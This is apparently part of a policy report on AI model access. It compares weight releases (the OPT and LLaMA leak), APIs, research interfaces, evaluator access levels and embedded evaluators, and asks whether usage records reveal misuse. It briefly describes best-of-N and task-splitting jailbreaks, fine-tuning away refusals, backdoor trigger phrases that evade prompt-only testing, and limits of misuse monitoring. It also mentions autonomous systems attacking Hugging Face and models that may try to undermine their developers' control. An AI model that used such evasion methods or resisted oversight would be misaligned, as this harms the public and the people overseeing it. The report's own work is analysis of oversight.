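A developer can also take applications and give approved applicants a copy of the weights. This resembles Mishkin's library, except that scholars take the manuscript home. Meta tried this approach with two language models.

The first was OPT-175B, which Meta built to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained in *OPT* that the models then available through APIs were difficult to study because outsiders could not get the full weights. They let anyone download the versions of OPT with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to request access to the largest, with 175 billion.

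By late July more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested access, and Meta (2022) had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, about 300 of them universities. It gave priority to people who had published research, had an email address at a university or industry laboratory, and described their plans in detail. Staff checked each request by hand. Meta screened applicants seriously, and in some respects required more of them than OpenAI does now in its research program.

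Once Meta approved applicants, it sent them a download link and lost most of its control over the model. The license prohibited commercial use, so Meta could object if it heard of a breach. But it could not count how often people ran the model, see their prompts, or switch off a copy.

It also had to trust every recipient, since one careless or dishonest person is enough to make a file public. If n recipients each have a probability p of leaking it, independently of one another, the probability of at least one leak is

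P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 668 recipients has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 49%. At 0.5% each, it is about 96%. The true probabilities are unknown, and many recipients were institutions where several people might have had access to the file. Still, small risks add up across this many recipients, so careful screening helps less than one might expect. With an API, the corresponding accident is a stolen password, which exposes one account that the provider can close.

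In February 2023 Meta shared its next model, LLaMA, in the same way, approving researchers case by case. Within days the model was public. CyberScoop reported that someone had posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and that copies spread by torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central site. Someone also proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. VICE called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

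LLaMA was also much easier to run than GPT-3. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of the size. The size and expense that OpenAI had cited in *OpenAI API* less than three years earlier had become a much lower barrier.

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to complain that anyone in the world could now use LLaMA "without monitoring or oversight" (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered offering an API or letting people run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's machines. They accepted that having the full model allows research that is harder with closed systems, and that people had also misused ChatGPT, although it ran only on OpenAI's servers.

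Their examples of what people had done with LLaMA were fairly mild. Some had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had built a chatbot, Alpaca, that they took down after it gave incorrect and troubling answers. The leak is good evidence that a file shared with approved people may not stay with them, but it provides little evidence of how much harm follows. The lack of worse examples isn't very reassuring because, as with GPT-2, nobody could monitor the copies.

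In July 2023, Meta offered the weights of its next model for commercial use as well as research, rather than moving its models behind an interface. *Llama 2* argued that open collaboration would make models better and safer, and would let small businesses build on them.

### What "full control" would require

Shevlane's argument is a comparison. An interface gives a developer far more control than publication does, and the experience with LLaMA and Fable 5 supports this. *Release Strategies and Language Models* makes the much stronger claim that a record of use would give the provider "full control over potential misuse". For that to be true, five conditions would all have to hold:

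1. The provider sees every call to the model.
2. It recognizes misuse when it sees it.
3. It acts before the harm is done.
4. It can keep the user from coming back.
5. The user cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere.

Consider everyone who sets out to misuse the model. The share of them that the scheme stops is

share stopped = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where each p is the proportion of cases in which that condition holds, among the cases where all the earlier ones held. If every p is 90%, the scheme stops about 59% of these people. The result can also never be higher than the smallest p. A provider that recognizes half of the misuse it sees will stop at most half, however quickly it acts and however well it checks identities. The formula leaves out people who never try because they know that the provider keeps records, so it understates the benefit somewhat.

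A provider can see every call to its model only if nobody else has the weights. It must also be able to examine the calls it serves, which zero data retention makes harder. Anthropic required retention for Fable 5 so that it could study and fix jailbreaks, and admitted that the requirement had "real costs" with customers.

Even a complete record may not reveal what a user intends. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak behind the June order consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. People who maintain software ask for this every day, and an attacker might use the same words. Providers can sometimes recognize misuse, however. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.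 This is a success for the interface, although OpenAI could report only the groups it had found.

How fast the provider must act depends on the type of misuse. Someone running a spam campaign needs thousands of messages, so a provider that notices after the first hundred can prevent most of the damage. Someone who needs one working piece of attack code has it as soon as the reply arrives, so the provider has to recognize the misuse before answering.

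The provider can close an account in seconds, but this achieves little unless the provider can also recognize the person, who may open another account or borrow a colleague's.

A provider has little control over whether an equivalent model exists elsewhere. OPT-175B, whose weights researchers could request, came out less than two years after the GPT-3 API. The gap is now shorter. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, wrote in July that people widely regard open models as three to six months behind the best closed ones, and that users can sometimes remove an open model's guardrails. On that estimate, a provider that fully met the other four conditions would keep a dangerous skill from determined people for perhaps half a year. That delay can help a great deal if defenders use it to fix their software, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

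## The cases for open weights and for deeper research access

A provider can refuse calls from researchers as well as attackers. Some critics of the interface want developers to publish their weights instead. Others want to keep the weights on the developer's servers but let approved researchers do much more than send prompts and read replies.

### Why publish the weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can start an experiment right away, without first describing it to the company whose model they are testing, and can publish whatever they find. They can fine-tune the model or switch off parts of it to see what changes. They can also repeat an experiment years later on their downloaded copy, which they couldn't do through an API if the provider had changed or retired the model.

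Freedom to publish matters most when the results are unfavorable to the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed extracts from the company's contracts with the outside organizations that test its models before release. The testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish their findings, including unfavorable ones, and the company treated anything they learned from an unreleased model as its confidential information. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers did publish.

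The US government adopted much of the case for openness in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* described open models as essential for academic research, which often depends on access to the weights, and as useful to businesses and governments whose data is too sensitive to send to a provider. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

Some good evidence for this view comes from people who favor controlled access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed what outside evaluators can do with different kinds of access. They found that methods for examining a model's internals had been most useful for uncovering harmful behavior and weaknesses in open models. As far as they could tell in January, no outside evaluators had yet used full access of this kind to test a closed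 model.

### The risk that a release adds

Supporters of open weights accept that some people will misuse them, but argue that a developer should consider only the marginal risk, meaning what the release adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, turned this idea into a procedure. An analyst names a specific threat, then works out how much harm it causes without open models and how well existing defenses cope. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

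In its simplest form,

added risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 200 of 1,000 would-be fraudsters succeed with the tools they have now, and 210 would succeed if they could also download a new model. Releasing the model adds ten successful fraudsters, not 210. If someone else would have published an equally good model six months later, the release adds those ten only for those six months.

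OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before it published gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to see whether it would reach what OpenAI classes as "High" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method, and OpenAI changed it in response. The assessors did not repeat the experiment, which OpenAI said needed equipment and skills that few organizations outside the large AI companies have. A test like this measures what an attacker could do with the model. The added risk is the difference between that and what the same attacker could do with models already available.

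Supporters of gated access have several replies. One is that each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged. If each of ten releases raises the expected harm by 5%, every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but together they raise it by 63%. Another is that a developer estimates the risk once, but the copies last for years, and in that time someone may find a better way to bring out a dangerous skill. Supporters also cite Shevlane's point that anyone with a copy can train away its safeguards.

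It is still right to ask how much risk a release would add, because a developer who ignores the alternatives will overstate what withholding a model achieves. But this argument for release is strongest for models no better than those people can already download, and weakest for the most capable models, which safety researchers most want to study. Evidence that attackers switch to open models would strengthen the case for release, because it would mean that restricting access stops fewer of them.

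### A research interface

Shevlane argues that developers can keep a model's weights private while still revealing some information about it, much as a sniffer dog signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. For example, a developer could let academics run interpretability tests, which investigate how a model works internally, without giving them the model.

An ordinary API returns text. A research interface also returns some of the numbers behind the text, of which the simplest are log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible tokens. They save a great deal of work when the behavior in question is rare. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous question with probability p. A researcher who can only collect n replies estimates p with a relative error of about

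√((1 − p) / (p × n))

If p is one in a thousand, the researcher needs about 100,000 replies to get this error down to 10%, and after 1,000 replies there is still a 37% chance that none was "yes". With log-probabilities, the researcher can read p from one forward pass. Log-probabilities help less with long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous advice in more ways than the researcher can list.

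Fine-tuning through the interface can help researchers tell whether a model lacks an ability or has learned not to use it. The researcher uploads examples, the developer's servers train a separate copy of the model on them, and the researcher sends prompts to that copy. A model may refuse to explain how to attack a computer network because it lacks the information or because it has learned to refuse. If a few dozen examples are enough to make it explain, the original model almost certainly contained the information.

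The deepest kind of interface exposes a model's activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input, and gradients measure how a small change in any of those numbers would affect the result. With activations, researchers can train a simple program called a probe to detect, for example, whether the model is stating something it internally represents as false. Gradients let them search efficiently for changes that break the model's safeguards, instead of trying prompts one at a time.

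All of this access can also leak the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use log-probabilities to infer details of a model's design. Language models generally produce the scores for all possible next tokens by multiplying a list of internal numbers by a fixed table. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens but the list has only 8,000 numbers, the scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. Someone who collects a few more than 8,000 complete sets of scores can count those ways and learn the length of the list, which indicates how large the model is. A provider can make this harder by returning only the most likely few tokens. Fine-tuning carries another risk, because a set of examples that removes a model's refusals is useful to attackers if it leaks.

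### Sending the code to the model

Researchers can also send the developer analysis code to run on the private model. They would first test the code on an open model with a similar design. The developer's staff would then check the code, run it, and examine the results before sending them back. Mishkin's comparison with census data fits this arrangement better than it fits an API. The arrangement is also more flexible, since researchers can run any analysis the developer accepts, including one that reads the model's weights.

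The developer still has to make sure that a large file of results doesn't have part of the model hidden in it, and the researchers have to trust that the developer ran their code on the right model and did not change the results. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer that run only agreed code, could help with both problems. Zero-knowledge proofs could help with the second, because they let someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. Neither was ready for routine use on large models in January, according to Charnock and colleagues. Both needed to become more efficient, and enclaves still required everyone involved to be online at the same time.

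### Access levels for evaluators

Companies and evaluators have a lot to negotiate about these methods, but they have lacked common terms for doing so. Charnock and colleagues proposed three Access Levels (AL) for people who test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model | Send prompts to the model, to versions without safeguards and to versions saved during training; read its written reasoning | Fine-tune it on any data; change how it picks tokens; see log-probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Read and change activations; use gradients; fine-tune it with a custom objective; test the filters directly |
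| Information | Sensitive topics included in or left out of the training data; the model's standing instructions; brief statements about internal tests; how well the filters perform | Settings for tools and for picking tokens; detailed methods of internal tests | Contents of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
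| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The levels are partly based on an interpretation of European rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that others could read the code differently.

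Evaluators had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, at most a quarter of the time that even the lowest level, AL1, requires. Evaluators can find obvious problems in that time, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. The proposal nevertheless describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" on the grounds that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing safeguards, such as API access and confidentiality agreements, can probably deal with those that remain.

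A company can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of access by providing another. For example, evaluators who are short of time need fewer samples if they have log-probabilities. But if someone has trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, evaluators who can only send prompts are very unlikely to guess the phrase, even if the company shows them all its training data.

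### Protection for good-faith testing

Evaluators with a contract have permission to attack a model, but most researchers don't. To test whether a model will help write malware, a researcher has to send much the same prompts as someone who wants the malware. Even members of OpenAI's research program must follow the company's usual policies. A researcher who reports a jailbreak may therefore have to admit to breaking the rules.

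In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that known jailbreaks go unfixed because researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them to companies, which can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it. They propose adopting computer security's norms of responsible disclosure, a term EFF accused OpenAI of misusing in 2019.

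In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend "targeted safe harbors." A safe harbor protects good-faith testers who follow established practice from the usual penalties. They want it targeted so that it doesn't also excuse people who cause real harm.

To be useful, such a promise has to protect researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, since an automatic filter may shut out a researcher long before any legal dispute begins. It is also hard to decide who qualifies, because an attacker who is caught can claim to have been doing research. The provider could make that excuse harder to use by asking researchers to register their tests in advance, but then researchers would again need the provider's permission.

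### Evaluators inside the company

Someone with complete access to a finished model still can't see what happened during its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, earlier that year. The problem arose well before the model's final version, so testing that version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend more on the company than on the model. For example, the company's monitoring may not cover every place where its staff use AI.

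In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, recommended that such evaluators work continuously and report in detail at least every quarter. Under its recommendations, they would cover at least how a company monitors its AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended.

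#### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work. Anthropic said it can't publish all its safety evidence, because some would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions.

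Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) pointed out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

This was a considerable improvement on the earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a METR review that began before the change. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have redacted any part of their review or stopped them from publishing it. It did neither, but readers had to trust that it hadn't.

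The team with deeper access published its first results on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The evaluators could therefore disagree with Anthropic publicly, which is perhaps the best evidence so far that the arrangement is worth having.

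Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that review. METR could say whether the company had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. A companion report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) noted that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders know what METR concluded and that evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

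Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers this a serious weakness. A financial auditor can apply settled standards, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot argue over it and develop such methods. This is close to the argument for open weights, but Cotra asks for public evidence, not necessarily public weights.

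#### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

The principles for assessors that OpenAI set out in September included time to fix any problems before the assessors published them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations, each with a different task. The agreements let OpenAI ask an assessor to delay publication and to remove confidential information.

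Six Apollo Research staff will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The pilot's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

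Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is frank about the limits:

- OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for further access.
- OpenAI sees the report before release and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.
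- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

In return, Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a large gap, because the risks of internal use were a main reason for putting evaluators inside companies.

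METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. METR chooses what to prioritize within the access that OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine models' internals, which is largely AL3 access. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

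Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees matters because they can point out what assessors have overlooked. OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

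The terms are still less restrictive than those in the contracts OpenAI published a year earlier, when testers needed its approval to publish at all. An assessor who can announce that the company removed something gives readers a reason to be suspicious, which discourages needless redactions, but readers still don't learn what the company removed.

### Security, staff and the people left out

Evaluators with deep access are attractive targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, someone systematically probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and has since spent more on security.

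A company can reduce this risk by having evaluators work in its offices and on its machines, which is one advantage of embedding them. It can also give them expiring accounts and log which files they open. But an evaluator who works for several competing companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and no technical barrier will prevent that.

Qualified people may be the scarcer resource. METR's work on the speed of Anthropic's progress took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. If each of the three areas GovAI lists needed that many people all year round, one company would require seven or eight evaluators and five companies nearly forty. The companies' own staff also have to answer questions and supervise access, though Charnock and colleagues think standard terms and a dedicated contact person would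 reduce this work.

Requiring evaluators to be independent further reduces the number who qualify. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. Amodei's comparison with bank regulators is too generous, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic suggests that Gyges goes too far in denying it any value as a check, but one unwelcome finding is weak evidence of its independence.

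Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. OpenAI's protocols already include rules on both. Even with such rules, auditors could rule out serious deception by the audited company only at the highest of the four levels of confidence that Brundage and colleagues define. The group considers the top two levels infeasible for now.

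All these forms of gated access favor people whom a company already knows and who can meet its security requirements. A doctoral student might want to study how a model represents grammar. The Access Levels were not written for that project, because it doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, and no company is likely to let the student work in its offices. The student can apply for OpenAI's research credits, but those pay only for public models. The student can also download an open model, examine every weight in it, and hope the findings also hold for the more capable models that remain gated.

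## Do usage records reveal misuse?

*Release Strategies and Language Models* relied on usage records to control misuse, which works only if someone can tell from a record that a use was harmful.

### What a record shows

A usage record contains the account, the time, the prompt and the reply. If the model was working as an agent that carried out tasks on other computers, the record can also include the commands it issued. A reviewer has to infer who was really using the account, what they wanted, and what they did with the reply.

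A prompt asking a model for a way past the login page of a hospital's website could come from a tester the hospital has hired or from a thief. Sometimes the same person is both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a hacker who stole companies' data and extorted them. The hacker also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims.

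Other records are clearer evidence of misuse. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group hid the software's purpose and divided the work among many sessions, but when a test launch apparently failed, it returned to Claude within hours to work out why.

A usage record is most convincing when it matches evidence from somewhere else. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduced six X posts, each from a different account, whose text matched a batch of comments that one ChatGPT account had generated. The comments or the posts alone could be innocent, but the match shows that someone was posing as several independent people.

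Even a very large operation can look innocent when each conversation is examined separately. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese company was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, and at least 25,000 people talked to these characters, which the company advertised as human. The company's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app. No single conversation showed that the person at the other end was paying to talk to someone they believed was real.

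### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider runs a misuse detector on 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to people misusing the model. The detector catches 95% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 95 misusers and about 1,000 honest users, so fewer than 9% of the flagged accounts belong to misusers.

In general,

share of flags that are right = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

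where b is the proportion of accounts that misuse the model, s is the proportion of misusers the detector catches, and f is the proportion of honest users it wrongly flags. The detector in the example is very accurate about any one account, but misusers are so rare that its few mistakes about honest users still outnumber its successes. To make half the flags right without catching fewer misusers, the provider would have to reduce its wrong flags from one in 1,000 honest users to about one in 10,500.

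Now suppose the provider limits access to 500 approved accounts and all the rates stay the same. The share of correct flags is still just under 9%, but the detector raises, on average, only about one flag for every two checks of the whole group. Staff can therefore read every flag carefully and ask the researcher for an explanation. They also have time to read some of the records that the detector did not flag, which is one of the few ways to learn what it misses.

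The rates would probably change in practice. If the provider screens applicants well, misuse falls, but each flag is more likely to be a false alarm. If it offers a more dangerous model, determined attackers may try harder to get in. With one misuser among the 500 accounts, about two thirds of the flags would be right.

The number of false alarms a provider can accept depends on what it does with a flagged request. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions and that some of the requests are harmless. A provider could not close accounts nearly that often, because losing an account harms a user much more than having a question sent to a weaker model.

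### When the content cannot settle the matter

In some fields, a better detector would help only a little, because honest and malicious users need the same information. In May 2026, for example, a classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help people develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

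Anthropic investigated partly because the application said the work would take place at a military research institute, but it still could not tell what the work was for. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic explicitly did not claim that the scientists in its five biology cases intended harm. Andrew Weber, a former US defense official who reviewed the findings before publication, went further than the evidence when he called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI.

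Anthropic banned the accounts without having to determine the scientists' intent, because they had got around its ban on use from certain countries. A provider would have a harder decision if an approved researcher in a permitted country sent the same prompts.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. If Anthropic is right, usage records cannot replace an application process, because reviewers need to know who the user is to interpret the prompts.

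### What the threat reports found

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered ten cases, including a job scam that probably came from Cambodia and covert influence attempts that may have been linked to Russia and Iran. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, listed eight case studies, most of them scams or covert influence campaigns. Anthropic's September 2026 report was much longer and included nine influence operations, six weapons or military procurement projects and five biology cases.

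Both companies depend on more than software that reads prompts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. A classifier's block led Anthropic to the chikungunya project, and it found the Yemeni group through its own investigations into suspected weapons work. But an outside group, All Eyes on Wagner, alerted it to a Russian operation that supplied propaganda to a radio station in the Central African Republic, even though Anthropic already had the operation's prompts on its servers.

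OpenAI uses human reviewers as well as automated systems. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, it said that it looks for patterns of behavior "rather than isolated model interactions".

It is harder to say how quickly the companies find misuse. Some of Anthropic's cases went on for a considerable time:

- A researcher planned experiments on bird flu over several weeks and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude.
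- Criminals used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.
- A French advertising firm published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. It registered the sites in mid-2025, so they had probably existed for months when Anthropic removed its account.

These are rough indications of how long misuse can last, and they may not be typical because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable. A break-in can take far less time. One attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Finding that attacker three weeks later would be too late to protect the first victim, though it may protect later ones.

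Records work better against propaganda. Social media companies usually see a campaign only once people are posting it, but an AI provider may see the planning and drafts. Anthropic said that most of the content it found had little or no genuine audience, and that it had stopped several operations before they could build one. The French firm's sites were among the failures. The campaigns' poor quality may partly explain these results, since fake news sites can fail to attract readers even when nobody intervenes.

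#### Bans and appeals

The number of accounts that Anthropic bans has grown quickly. Anthropic reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the number for the previous six months.

Most of these people were not necessarily doing anything dangerous. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a country it does not serve, and one offender can own thousands of accounts. By comparison, Anthropic's study of misuse in cybersecurity drew on 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026.

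Successful appeals give some idea of how many bans were mistaken. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3%. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or nearly 11%. The higher rate may mean that faster enforcement had become less careful, though Anthropic may also have become more generous with appeals.

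The reversals amount to only 0.4% of the bans in 2026, but the true error rate could be much higher or somewhat lower for some kinds of account. Someone who has lost a throwaway account will probably open another instead of appealing. An honest user may give up or not know how to prove that a suspicious prompt was innocent.

### The misuse nobody found

A threat report lists only the misuse that a company noticed. The figure that would show how well its monitoring works is

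share found = cases found / (cases found + cases missed)

and the company doesn't know the second number in the denominator. If it reports 20 cases, it may have found 20 out of 25 or 20 out of 2,000. If it reports 40 the next year, misuse may have doubled or its investigators may have improved.

A provider may also see only part of a case. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported that people sometimes use different AI models at different stages of an operation. The dating company, for instance, used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies, so each provider had records of only one part of the work. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding people who used several models.

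Even a finding of no misuse is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on its Fable or Mythos models in the period it covered. Attackers may have stayed away, been stopped by the safeguards, or gone unnoticed. Some evidence supports the first two explanations. Anthropic watched employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, try to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills and then move to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. But Anthropic could observe this only because it had detected the activity, so the case doesn't show whether other attackers went unnoticed.

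A provider could estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing the results of two independent ways of finding it. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Suppose automated detection finds 60 operations, outside tips reveal 20, and five appear on both lists. Automated detection found a quarter of the operations that the tips revealed. If it found a quarter of all operations, there were about 240, and the two methods together missed about 165. The estimate would probably be too low, because clumsy operations are more likely than careful ones to appear on both lists.

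Another method is to pay testers to misuse the model secretly and count how many of them the monitoring team catches. This measures detection directly, but only for the tricks the testers think of. Either estimate would be better evidence of how useful usage records are than another list of successes.

### The dispute over storage

A provider can check a prompt when it arrives and then delete it, or store it and look for patterns later. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring storage for its most capable models, including for business customers who had zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and replies for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, then deletes them unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

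Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each version has a 1% chance, independently of the others, then 300 versions give

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If a user sends 300 prompts as part of an attack, a filter that examines each prompt separately could block 99% of them and still fail to stop the attack. Someone who saw all 300 together would recognize it immediately.

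The provider could catch this attack without storing any text, by counting how many prompts from each account it has blocked. But counting won't help if the user spreads the attempts over many accounts or sends prompts that no filter would block. An Iranian group that wrote spying software did both. It worked through 16 organizations, each with a single user, and broke its projects into harmless-looking web development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were less consistent when the group divided the work into smaller sessions.

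Alibaba's campaign to distill Claude was also easier to detect across all its accounts than in a single one. At its peak, it made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 a day per account, which might not look unusual for a business that runs automated software.

There are therefore strong reasons to store some records, but they don't establish how long a provider should keep them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that Anthropic had never shown why the period should be 30 days. Some of the projects Anthropic uncovered lasted for weeks, and a patient attacker could wait more than a month between steps.

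#### What customers objected to

In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers and might hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential.

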